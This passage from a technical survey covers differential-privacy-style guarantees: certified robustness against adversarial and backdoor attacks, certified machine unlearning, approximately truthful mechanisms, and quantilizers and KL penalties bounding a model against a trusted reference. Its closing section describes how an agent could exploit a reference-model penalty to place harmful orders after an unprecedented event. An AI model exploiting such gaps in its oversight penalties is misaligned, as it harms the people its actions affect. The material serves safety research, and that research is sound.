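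The method also gives certificates for DP-SGD, and its evaluation covers MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reports that Liu and co-authors overlooked how the possible effect on a training step grows with the number of poisoned records, and it corrects their analysis.

Rose and Oprea use randomly sampled and noisy training data instead of DP-SGD. In one test, a classifier had to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 while an attacker could change 2% of the training images and the test image, each by a distance of up to 1. Its certified accuracy was over 45%, while an earlier method could not certify any accuracy once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. But 45% is not yet useful protection, because a program that always answers "1" is immune to every attack and right about half the time. The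 method also requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Limits of the certificate

PixelDP's privacy inequality holds for every image, but its certificate also depends on p and q, which differ from image to image. A good result on a test set therefore shows only that similar images will often get certificates. To find the radius for a new image, the system must first classify noisy copies of it. A certified answer can also be wrong, for example when the classifier confidently mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign.

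The certificate covers only attacks within the chosen distance, and real attackers can exceed it. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks do not fit any such limit. A sticker that changes 100 pixel values from black to white moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 10, far beyond the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can also move it a large distance, even though it looks the same to a person. Privacy has a natural unit of protection, one person's record, but there is no equally natural measure of how much an image can change while still showing the same thing.

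A given Euclidean radius also protects against smaller per-pixel changes as the number of pixels grows. If an attacker can change each of d pixel values by up to r, the total Euclidean distance can be r√d. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3, or about 150,000, values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.64 protects against changes of only 0.0017 per value, less than half the gap between adjacent values in an image file. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that this √d penalty is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. However, larger images remain recognisable with more noise, so Cohen and colleagues argue that σ, and with it the Euclidean radius, can grow with resolution.

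Floating-point arithmetic can invalidate the proof, as Mironov showed for differentially private databases. The theorem covers every classifier, including one that examines the last digits of each noisy pixel. The noisy values have gaps that depend on the original pixel value, so a contrived classifier could answer "stop" only when the original image could have produced every value. It would answer "stop" on every noisy copy of the original and receive a large certified radius, but a tiny change to many of the original's pixels could change its answer on nearly every noisy copy. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but it would still be a counterexample to the guarantee.

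### Language models

Numerical noise can't be added directly to words, so a system can hide words at random instead. Suppose a language model labels randomly masked copies of a request as harmful or harmless, and each copy shows each word independently with probability 10%. If an attacker replaces four words, a copy shows none of them with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the attack can change the probability of a label by at most 34 percentage points. A request that the model labelled harmful on 90% of copies would still get that label on at least 56%. With five replaced words, the guaranteed share falls to 49%, which is no longer a majority, so the certificate fails.

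Certificates of this kind suit text classifiers facing attacks that change only a few words. They offer little protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training), since these can add whole paragraphs or rephrase a request completely. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers. Two runs of a chatbot rarely produce the same paragraph, so it is easier to certify a label such as "harmful" than the reply itself. The 2026 work on joint training-time and test-time certificates mentions one smoothing method designed for language tasks, but its own results, like Rose and Oprea's, are for classifiers of small images.

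## Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning applies the privacy inequality to two ways of producing a model, whereas randomized smoothing applies it to two versions of an image. One way is to delete Alice's record from a model that was trained on it, and the other is to train a model without her record from the start.

### The definition

Guo and co-authors gave the usual definition in 2020. Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset and F the set of records to forget. A deletion algorithm U takes the trained model, the data and F, and returns a new model. It is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every D, every F and every set S of possible models,

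Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped.

Differential privacy has to protect everyone in advance, because nobody knows during training who will later object. A deletion algorithm is given the records it has to hide, and the original model may reveal everything about a person until they request deletion. This makes certified unlearning easier to achieve, but it also means the guarantee covers only the model produced by the deletion.

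### Removing a record with a Newton step

Guo and co-authors' algorithm works for linear models such as logistic regression, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss, and at the minimum the slope of the loss is zero. Removing Alice's record changes the loss, so its slope at the old weights is no longer zero. A Newton step divides this slope by the curvature of the loss to estimate how far the minimum has moved.

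Suppose a model has one weight, the records are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is the sum of squared distances from the weight to the records. The loss is lowest at the mean, 5. Without the 9, the slope at 5 is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8 and the curvature is 4. Moving the weight down the slope by 8/4 = 2 gives 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The step is exact here because the curvature is constant. In logistic regression the curvature changes with the weights, so the step ends close to the new minimum but leaves a small slope, called the residual gradient. Guo and co-authors prove an upper limit on its size.

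Even a small residual could reveal the deletion, since retraining would have left none. To hide it, the owner adds a random term b · w to the loss during the original training, where w is the weights and b is Gaussian noise. Training then stops where the slope of the data's own loss is −b. After a deletion with residual u, the slope of the remaining data's loss is u − b. Retraining with b − u in place of b would have produced exactly the same weights. When u is small compared with the noise, b and b − u are almost equally likely, so nobody can reliably tell whether the weights came from deletion or retraining. The residual has the same role here as sensitivity has in a noisy count.

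Residuals from successive deletions add up. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard Gaussian formula allows a total residual of about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 and each deletion leaves a residual of at most 0.001, the owner can process about 200 deletions before having to retrain with fresh noise.

The argument requires a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single minimum, so that each tilt corresponds to one set of weights. Neural network losses do not have this shape.

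Anyone who saw the model both before and after a deletion can also get around the guarantee by comparing the two versions. In the example, the mean of three records was 5 and the mean of the remaining two is 3, so the deleted record was 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9. The deletion was exact (ε = 0), but it still exposed the number its owner wanted removed. Researchers have used the same kind of comparison to reconstruct deleted records from trained models.

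### How many deletions a model can absorb

Private training provides certified unlearning without any deletion algorithm. If the training algorithm has ε = 0.1 per record and δ = 0, group privacy gives ε = 2 for any 20 records. The owner can therefore certify the deletion of those 20 records at ε = 2 without changing the model. For 200 records, the same reasoning gives ε = 20, which guarantees almost nothing.

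*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) compares differentially private training with a dedicated deletion algorithm by their deletion capacity, the largest number of records an owner can delete before the expected loss on new data rises more than 0.01 above the best possible. For n records and d weights, private training has a capacity of order n/√d. The deletion algorithm, for convex losses, has a capacity of at least order n/d^(1/4). With a million records and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, private training allows 10,000 deletions and the deletion algorithm allows at least 100,000.

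The two capacities differ because the noise has to cover different distances. Deleting m records can move the minimum by a distance of order m/n, and in private training the noise must cover all of it. Sekhari and colleagues first take a Newton step, which leaves an error of order (m/n)², and then add only enough noise to cover that error. Each of the d weights gets its own noise, so the total noise is √d times the noise on a single weight. The model therefore stays accurate as long as √d · (m/n) is small under private training, or √d · (m/n)² is small after a Newton step. Solving each condition for m gives the two capacities.

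Even perfect retraining can give a skewed result, because the people who ask for deletion may be unrepresentative. If 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give 500 heads and the owners of 100 heads ask for deletion, the estimated chance of heads falls from 50% to about 44%.

Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need the rest of the training data, but it does need a stored summary of the loss's curvature. For a model with d weights, this summary takes about d² numbers, which is 100 million for 10,000 weights and a trillion for a million weights. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, prove that on some convex problems, a deletion algorithm needs some such record of the data to handle more deletions than private training already allows. With only the model and the deletion request, it can handle at most on the order of n/√d deletions, where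 n is the number of training examples.

A model alone may not determine what the correct model would be after a deletion. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, the records {2, 4, 9} and {1, 9} both have a mean of 5, but deleting the 9 should give 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Here, storing the number of records along with the mean would be enough to compute the new mean. Radić and colleagues conclude that, in general, a model built for this kind of deletion may have to retain more about its training data than an ordinary model does.

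That is a drawback in a privacy measure, because an intruder could steal whatever the owner stores. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) proposes a weaker definition that protects only against an attacker who can obtain what the system still holds. Under this definition, an owner who trains on a small, well-chosen part of the data has less to protect and update.

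### Repeated requests

Some of the rules for combining private algorithms also apply to certified unlearning. Huang and Canonne prove that an unlearning guarantee still holds after post-processing, and that k successive deletions, each with guarantee ε, together have guarantee kε. Both results assume that the deletion algorithm stores nothing beyond the model. The rule for successive deletions also assumes that the algorithm leaves the model unchanged when it receives no deletion request.

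Such results normally treat deletion requests as fixed in advance. But Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) observe in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that people are more likely to request deletion after finding out what a model decided about them. They credit Gupta and co-authors with identifying the problem in 2021.

Suppose an owner splits the records at random into two groups, trains a model on each and averages their predictions. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the model whose group contained it. This is exact if deletion requests don't depend on the split. But if people can tell from the published models who is in the first group, and all of its members ask to leave, only the second group remains. If that group has 50 people, retraining from scratch would almost never put them all in one group, so the result is very different from what retraining would produce,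 even though the owner carried out every deletion correctly.

According to *Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* (2022), Gupta and co-authors' general remedy uses differential privacy. If the published models reveal very little about the random split, later deletion requests can depend on it only slightly, so a guarantee for requests fixed in advance still approximately holds. In this case, differential privacy protects the algorithm's random choices rather than anyone's record.

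### Neural networks

Without a convex loss, the owner needs another way to limit how far apart the two histories can be. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do this by force:

1. Shrink the trained weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most C₀.
2. Train on the remaining data for T steps, limiting the gradient at each step to length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise to the weights.
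3. Continue with ordinary training on the remaining data, without noise.

Compare a run that starts from the owner's model with one that starts from a model trained without Alice's record. After the first stage the two sets of weights are at most 2C₀ apart, whatever the network and however the owner trained it. Neither run uses her record again, so each draw of noise can hide part of the gap. The gradients in the two runs may still differ and push the weights further apart, which is why the method limits their length. With a learning rate of γ, a sufficient noise variance is

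σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

C₀ reflects the initial gap, and T steps can add up to γC₁T to it. The division by T accounts for the fresh noise added at each step. The variance is lowest at T = C₀/(γC₁). The last stage needs no noise because it is post-processing.

In a variant called model clipping, the owner limits the length of the weights after every step instead of the length of the gradient. Each noisy step then multiplies δ by a factor below 1, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

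Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network of 20,000 weights, deleting a random tenth of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They counted the passes through the data needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Accuracy | Retraining | All the noise added at once | Limited gradients with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

With limited gradients, the saving over retraining falls from 44% at the 40% target to 23% at the 50% target, and Koloskova and colleagues accept that retraining may be better for an owner with enough computing power. They also tested a larger network already trained on public images, replacing and retraining only its last layers. Unlearning reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, after 32 passes, while retraining took 34. A privately trained version that relied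 on group privacy never exceeded 20% accuracy in 50 passes, even with ε = 50.

One reason to expect small savings is that the proof does not rely on models trained with and without Alice's record usually being similar. It covers any two starting points within the length limit, including an untrained network. So if the procedure almost always reaches 40% accuracy within ten passes when it starts from the old model, then at ε = 1 it must also do so in more than a third of runs that start from an untrained one. The guarantee therefore limits how much the old model can help, even with what it learned from records that nobody asked to delete.

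In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, for example, each noisy step halved the existing weights, so 30 steps shrank the original values about a billionfold. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then overtook retraining after about one pass of ordinary training. Koloskova and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that useful information survived, but the proof and the halving imply that little could have.

Other methods keep more of the old model by assuming more about the loss. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), by Mu and Klabjan, returns to a checkpoint from earlier in training, trains from there on the remaining data and adds noise at the end. Its proof requires a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient cannot change by more than a constant L times the distance moved. A step with learning rate γ can then widen the gap between two runs by a factor of at most 1 + γL. If γL is 0.01, a thousand steps could widen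 it about 21,000-fold, and the noise must cover this worst case. Many networks are not smooth, and for those that are, L is hard to calculate. The proof also covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas developers normally use minibatches.

### An audit of deletion methods

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo published *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, which tests certified methods and popular methods that have no proofs. Koloskova and Koyejo had helped develop one of the certified methods, model clipping.

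The auditor sets aside some records and divides them into batches. On each run, the owner trains a model on a random half of the batches along with the rest of the data, then deletes that half from the model. The auditor sees only the resulting model and guesses which batches were used in training. If the deletion worked, deleted batches should look like batches that were never used, and about half the guesses should be right. Two models that are each within ε of the same retrained model are within 2ε of each other, so the auditor halves the lower bound inferred from the guesses to get a lower bound on ε.

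The main test used a small network trained on CIFAR-100, with 4,500 images to forget. The auditors chose these images either at random or mostly from categories absent from the remaining data. Methods without a valid proof for this network gave these lower limits on ε:

| Deletion method | Random images | Separate categories |
|---|---|---|
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 10 |
| Training to raise the loss on the forgotten images | 79.5 | 86 |
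| Further training on the remaining images | 81.5 | 84 |

The method with the highest limit does have a proof, but only for convex losses. It uses a Newton-style step similar to Guo and co-authors'. The result suggests how badly the guarantee can fail when an owner ignores its assumptions.

For model clipping the lower limit was close to zero at every setting, and for rewind-to-delete it was small. The difference in size is partly due to the audit's design. For the certified methods the auditors used only six batches of 750 images, because the effect of smaller batches was too faint. There are only 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, so under the audit's formula, perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have supported a limit of only about 3.2. More importantly, the guesses about model clipping were no better than chance, even when its proved ε was as high as 100,000. Either the method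 deletes data far better than its proof guarantees, or the auditors missed something. In one of two simpler tests with convex losses, where stronger audits are possible, the lower limit was about 2.5 for a proved ε of 10.

Methods without proofs did not always fail. One alternates between learning from the remaining images and unlearning the forgotten ones. For separate categories, its lower limit fell from 66 to 0 when it ran the unlearning step more often. On a small model of Shakespeare's text, the lower limits for methods without proofs ranged from 0.17 to 16, but the audit tested no certified method there for comparison. The main tests also assume δ = 0, while the certified methods have a positive δ, so a high lower limit would not strictly have refuted their guarantees.

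### Influence and behaviour

Cooper and co-authors objected in 2024 that removing records does not remove knowledge from a model or prevent harmful outputs. Suppose an owner deletes a chemistry textbook because it explains how to make a poison, but other books in the training data explain it too. A model retrained without the textbook might still give the recipe 90% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the certificate guarantees that the model gives the recipe at least 89% of the time after the deletion. The inequality holds in both directions, so a deletion algorithm that also suppressed the recipe would violate it.

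This is a sound objection to using certified unlearning as a safety measure, but not to the definition itself. Alice's request concerns the influence of her record, and the comparison with retraining describes that influence exactly. Koloskova and colleagues make the same distinction between removing data points and removing concepts, such as everything a language model has learned about Harry Potter. Work on removing concepts usually has no formal guarantees. Retraining supplies a standard for data points because anyone can specify a dataset without Alice's record, but it is much less clear what a model without a concept should output.

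Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, offer two guarantees that do not rely on a retrained model. The first limits how much information the model's output carries about an attribute such as gender, including through indirect clues. They cite a recruiting model that kept favouring men after its developers removed explicit mentions of gender, because details such as attendance at a women's college revealed it. The second guarantee, for deleted records, limits how well the output reveals whether an input came from the retained data alone or from a mixture that also includes the deleted records. An auditor can check this with the model and the original dataset. But both guarantees require somebody to identify the attribute or the records, and neither covers an open-ended category such as harmful advice.

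### Large language models

The strongest guarantees that apply to large language models in 2026 come from how the owner trains them, not from a deletion algorithm. Retraining a model without a record deletes that record exactly, but takes an enormous amount of computation. Differentially private training also works for models of any size. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which covers one sequence of text at a time, is also a deletion guarantee for that sequence, with the same ε and δ and no change to the model.

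Koloskova and colleagues' method does not depend on the type of network, but it adds noise to every weight it retrains, and they name the number of weights as its main limitation. The largest network they trained entirely themselves had 20,000 weights, while large language models have billions. The text model in the 2026 audit predicted Shakespeare one character at a time. Xu and Strohmer cite a companion paper's experiments on large language models, but describe them as empirical support.

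An owner could also adapt a public language model by training a small added part on private data, then delete records from that part alone. Koloskova and colleagues certified their larger image network this way, since the layers trained on public images never changed. The certificate would cover only the private data, so it would not help someone whose writing was in the public text used to train the original model.

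## Approximate truthfulness in mechanism design

The privacy proofs so far take people's records as given, but people who supply their own data may lie if a lie gets them a better result. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for turning people's reports into outcomes, such as a price, the winner of an auction or the site of a hospital. A rule is truthful if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In a Vickrey auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a winner cannot lower the price by bidding less. Truthfulness here concerns people's incentives to report honestly, not the honesty of an AI system.

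Exactly truthful rules are scarce. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may have any preferences and no money changes hands, a truthful rule that can choose among three or more outcomes must always follow the wishes of one particular person. Designers have therefore also looked for rules under which people can gain very little by lying.

### A bound on the gain from lying

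In 2007 McSherry and Talwar observed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that every differentially private rule has this property. Let M be a rule that is ε-differentially private in the reports. Let x be the reports when Ann tells the truth and y the same reports with hers replaced by a lie. If u(o) is the utility she gets from outcome o, and is never negative, then

E[u(M(y))] = Σ u(o) · Pr[M(y) = o] ≤ e^ε · Σ u(o) · Pr[M(x) = o] = e^ε · E[u(M(x))].

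The lie therefore multiplies her expected utility by at most e^ε. If her utility is always between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, she gains at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) also proves the converse. If the inequality holds for every non-negative utility function, it holds for the function that is 1 on any given set of outcomes and 0 elsewhere, which gives the definition of differential privacy.

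If some outcomes have negative utility, a lie can change Ann's expected utility from zero to something positive, so no multiplicative factor bounds the change. The limit of 0.105 on her gain still holds as long as the utilities of her best and worst outcomes differ by at most 1, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change what she gains by lying.

By group privacy, k people who coordinate their lies can multiply their combined expected utility by at most e^(kε), which is about 1.5 for four people with ε = 0.1. Paying one another doesn't help them, since payments within the group leave its total unchanged. Exactly truthful rules may lack this protection. Suppose three bidders in a Vickrey auction value a painting at £1,000, £900 and £300. The top bidder should pay £900, but if the runner-up agrees to stay out, the price falls to £300 and the two can split the £600 saving.

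Composition gives a similar limit for repeated use. If a seller holds ten auctions with ε = 0.01 each, lying can multiply a bidder's expected utility over all ten by at most e^0.1. By contrast, a seller who learns from a Vickrey auction that Ann values a painting at £1,000 could demand that much for the next painting, which gives her a reason to bid less in the first auction.

### Auctioning software

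McSherry and Talwar applied the idea to digital goods, such as software, which a seller can copy without limit at almost no cost. The seller wants the single price that brings in the most revenue. Suppose Ann and Ben each value a program at £1, Cal values it at 50p, and the seller considers only those two prices. If all three bid honestly, charging £1 brings in £2 and charging 50p brings in £1.50, so the seller charges £1. If Ann bids 50p instead, charging £1 brings in only £1, so the seller switches to 50p and Ann saves 50p.

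Adding noise to the best price would be a poor remedy. At £1.01 nobody buys, so a penny of noise can reduce the revenue from £2 to nothing. McSherry and Talwar's solution, the exponential mechanism, chooses at random from a list of options and favours those with high scores. It gives option r a probability proportional to

e^(ε · q(r) / (2Δ)),

where q(r) is the score of r, here its revenue, and Δ is the most that one report can change any option's score. A change in one report multiplies each option's weight by at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights, which the rule divides by to get probabilities, also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

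In the auction Δ is £1, because one bidder adds at most £1 to the revenue at any price. With ε = 0.1 the probabilities are:

| Price | Revenue if Ann bids £1 | Probability | Revenue if Ann bids 50p | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £2.00 | 50.6% | £1.00 | 49.4% |
| 50p | £1.50 | 49.4% | £1.50 | 50.6% |

Once the rule has drawn a price, everyone who bid at least that much must buy. Ann gains 50p if the price is 50p and nothing if it is £1, so on average she gains 24.7p by bidding honestly and 25.3p by lying. Lying now gains her only 0.6p more than honesty, instead of 50p more.

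With three bidders, the price is almost a coin toss, which costs the seller about 25p on average. The gap between the scores grows with the number of bidders, so with 200 bidders at £1 and 100 at 50p, the rule picks £1 about 92% of the time. With ten times as many bidders, it almost always picks £1.

The exponential mechanism picks one of N options whose score is within (2Δ/ε) · ln(N/β) of the best, with probability at least 1 − β. If there are 10,000 bidders with values up to £1, 10,000 evenly spaced prices, and ε = 0.1, the seller loses at most about £280 compared with the best single price, with at least 99% probability. For a million bidders and a million prices, the limit rises only to about £370. Roth compares this with the best exactly truthful auction he knows of, whose loss bound grows with the square root of the number of bidders and would therefore rise tenfold.

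### When every report is nearly optimal

In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) raise the serious objection that differential privacy limits what a person can lose by lying as much as what they can gain, because it limits the effect of their report. If a town uses a differentially private rule to choose a site for a park, a resident who fills in the form at random does almost as well as one who answers carefully. But the rule is guaranteed to choose a good site only if nearly everyone answers truthfully.

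The auction avoids part of this problem by making bids binding. Cal's bid barely affects the price, but it does affect whether he has to buy. If he bids £1 for a program he values at 50p, he has to pay £1 about half the time and loses 26p on average. Roth proves more generally that if truth is the best report for every fixed price, and the rule chooses the price privately, then truth is still nearly optimal but many lies are not.

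Binding bids don't stop Ann's lie, though. Buying at £1 gains her nothing, so she loses nothing by bidding 50p, and doing so makes the lower price more likely whatever the others bid. The same is true of everyone who values the program at £1. If all 200 such bidders in the larger auction reason this way, the price will almost certainly be 50p and the seller will get £150 instead of £200. Nissim and colleagues warn that lying can dominate truth in this way and leave the designer worse off. Each bidder gains only about a fifth of a penny by being the first to lie, so the auction works if people lie only when they have a noticeable reason to, but the proof doesn't establish that they will behave this way.

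### A small chance of punishment

Nissim and colleagues make telling the truth strictly better than lying, without using money. Their rule usually runs the exponential mechanism, but occasionally it ignores the group's preferences and makes each person act on their own report.

In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes. Suppose each person grades the programmes 3, 2 and 1, and later attends whichever funded programme they prefer. If the government funds the two with the highest total grades, someone may give their second choice the lowest grade to help their favourite beat it.

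To prevent this, the government uses the exponential mechanism 95% of the time, with ε = 0.01 and each pair's total grades as its score. The other 5% of the time, it funds a random pair and sends each person to whichever of the two they claimed to prefer.

- Under the exponential mechanism everyone can attend at least their second choice, so their result is worth 2 or 3. A lie gains at most e^0.01 − 1, or about 0.01 grades.
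- Any false ranking puts at least one pair of programmes in the wrong order. The random draw picks that pair a third of the time, and the liar then has to attend the worse programme. Over the whole rule this costs at least 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017 grades.

Telling the truth is therefore best for each person, whatever the others do. With 100,000 people, the exponential mechanism has a 99% chance of picking a pair whose total is within about 0.023 grades per person of the best. A larger population allows a smaller ε and a smaller chance of punishment, and Nissim and colleagues show that the total loss shrinks roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n) for n people. Letting one random person decide everything would also punish lies, but each person would have only a 1/n chance of deciding, so the deterrent would shrink toward zero as the population grew.

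The method works only if the designer can restrict what people do after the outcome is chosen, and if people with different preferences would respond differently to at least one outcome. It doesn't work for a town choosing one park that everyone will use, because residents make no later choice that the town could restrict. If money is available, payments can replace the restrictions. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) credits *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) with showing that suitable payments make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful.

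### Private mediators

Kearns and colleagues study a mediator that can only give advice. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, illustrate it with a navigation service. Every driver in a city reports a starting point and destination, and the service suggests a route to each driver. Drivers may ignore the suggestions, so the service must find an equilibrium, in which each driver's suggested route is the best one for them given the routes the others take.

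One driver hardly affects the others' journeys, but one report can still change which equilibrium the service picks. Kearns and colleagues give the example of people who each go to the beach or the mountains. Suppose 501 prefer the mountains and 500 prefer the beach. Those who prefer the mountains get a payoff of 10 each if everyone goes there and 5 if everyone goes to the beach. Both outcomes are equilibria because nobody wants to go somewhere alone. A mediator that sends everyone to the place the minority prefers will choose the beach. But if one person who prefers the mountains claims to prefer the beach, those reporting a preference for the mountains become the minority, so the mediator sends everyone there and the liar's payoff doubles.

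Ordinary differential privacy would prevent this but would also make the advice useless, since Ann's directions have to depend on her destination. Kearns and colleagues therefore define joint differential privacy, which requires only that the suggestions to everyone else, taken together, be differentially private in Ann's report, and likewise for every other person. A false report then barely changes what the others do and gets Ann directions to the wrong place. This answers the indifference objection better than ordinary differential privacy does, because her own result still depends on what she reports.

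If the mediator finds an equilibrium in which a player can gain at most α by disobeying, then a player can gain at most about 2ε + α by lying, disobeying or doing both. Kearns and colleagues give algorithms that compute such an equilibrium by adding noise to a learning process. Pai and Roth calculate that with n players the total gain can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it requires sixteen times as many players.

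This guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones because it assumes that everyone else reports truthfully and follows the advice. A 2013 revision of Kearns and colleagues' paper also assumes that people who use the mediator cannot lie to it, and shows that people gain little by choosing not to use it. But the mediator needs no power to enforce its advice or make payments, unlike the earlier mediators that the paper discusses.

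### People who value privacy

Punishing lies works because a person's result depends heavily on their report. But this also means that anyone who sees the result learns something about the report. If the government assigns Ann to one of the two programmes, her new classmates know which one she claimed to prefer. David Xiao raised the general question in a 2011 paper titled "Is privacy compatible with truthfulness?"

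The Vickrey auction belongs to a family of rules that maximise the total value to everyone and charge each person for the loss they cause the others. Pai and Roth report that these rules have a differentially private version for any choice among outcomes. This version remains exactly truthful for people who care only about the outcome, and the designer can give up some of the total value to get a smaller ε.

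A small reward for truth may not cover the cost of disclosure for people who also care about what their report reveals. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) models that cost as ε · v, where v measures how much the person stands to lose in future. If Ann could lose £1,000 when her employer finds out that she wants to retrain, then her cost in this model is £10 at ε = 0.01. She may not tell the truth if it earns her only pennies more than a lie. A designer could pay her £10 to take part, but would have to rely on her own report of v, which she has a reason to exaggerate.

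Pai and Roth call this model perhaps the simplest and most naïve, and ε only bounds the harm, so the actual harm may be much smaller. Modelling why people value privacy can also give surprising results. In one model they describe, a seller charges returning customers more, and customers can hide their earlier purchases. If hiding is free, everyone hides, yet customers are worse off and the seller is better off. Customers who expect the seller to recognise them may delay their first purchase, but they lose that reason to wait once they can hide.

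## Bounding a model against a trusted reference

Differential privacy limits how far one algorithm's output probabilities can differ between two inputs. A similar limit can apply to two models given the same input. If a new model never makes any output more than 100 times as likely as a trusted reference model does, then outputs that the reference model almost never produces are also rare in the new model. The strength of this guarantee depends on how the reference model was chosen.

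### Quantilizers

An agent that maximises a score can do great harm if the score leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash. It announces a paper by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that proposes a safer kind of agent, the quantilizer.

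A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution P over actions, such as the trades a competent human trader might make, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by expected score and samples from the top fraction q of P. If there are 1,000 equally likely trades and q = 0.01, it picks one of the ten best at random. If some trades are more likely than others, it keeps their relative probabilities. The definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) handles ties at the cut-off the same way.

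Let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Sampling from the top fraction multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action a. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a) · c(a) = E_P[c] / q.

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted distribution. This holds for every such cost, including ones nobody thought to measure. If the human trader's choices would crash the market one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would crash it at most one time in 10,000.

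The quantilizer reaches this limit if every trade that causes a crash is in the top 1%. That could happen, since a reckless trade may also be very profitable. A smaller q gives higher scores but less protection, and at q = one in a million the bound would allow a crash every time. The factors also multiply over separate choices, so ten choices at q = 0.01 have a combined factor of 10²⁰. A designer would do better to rank whole ten-step plans and apply q once.

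Unlike the bound in differential privacy, this one limits only how much more likely an action can become, not how much less likely. A quantilizer may give zero probability to something the trader often does, because the aim is to avoid new harms, not to hide which distribution produced the action.

### When the reference is a prediction

Nobody can write down the probabilities of a human trader's actions, so developers would have to learn P from examples. The bound then compares the agent with a prediction of the trader's actions instead of with the trader.

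The same problem affects a related method for training language models, in which developers reward the model for good answers and subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from a reference model. KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's. In 2024 Michael Cohen and co-authors argued that such a penalty can fail when the reference is a Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour.

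Suppose the predictor considers two hypotheses about the trader. Under the first, the trader always trades normally. Under the second, the trader trades normally until some event that has never happened before, then places the same harmful order every day. Both hypotheses fit the past data equally well, so no amount of data from before the event can rule out the second. If the second hypothesis has a weight of one in 1,000, the predictor gives a probability of at least one in 1,000 to the whole series of harmful orders after the event, however long the series is.

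An agent that always places the harmful order after the event therefore incurs a total penalty of at most log₂ 1,000 (about 10 bits), while its reward may grow every day. The real trader would never have placed the order. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranked whole plans using this predictor would also be at risk, because it could follow the harmful plan up to 10% of the time.

### Near access-freeness

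For copyright, developers can train a suitable reference themselves. To prove infringement in the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with one that never had access. For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y,

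p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

Adding up this inequality over all outputs that resemble C shows that p is at most 2^k times as likely to copy C as a model that never saw it. Such a model normally has only a tiny chance of copying a long work by accident. The chance is large if the user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, but Vyas and colleagues regard copying as the right result in that case.

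The definition looks like differential privacy with k in place of ε, but it restricts only a model's outputs, so a model that stored its entire training set in its weights could satisfy it. Leaking a few bits is also more acceptable for copyright than for privacy, because copyright does not protect very short phrases, whereas a single bit can reveal a diagnosis.

Training a separate reference for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two halves and train a model on each. If each work appears in only one half, one of the two models, q₁ or q₂, never saw it. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two:

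p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z.

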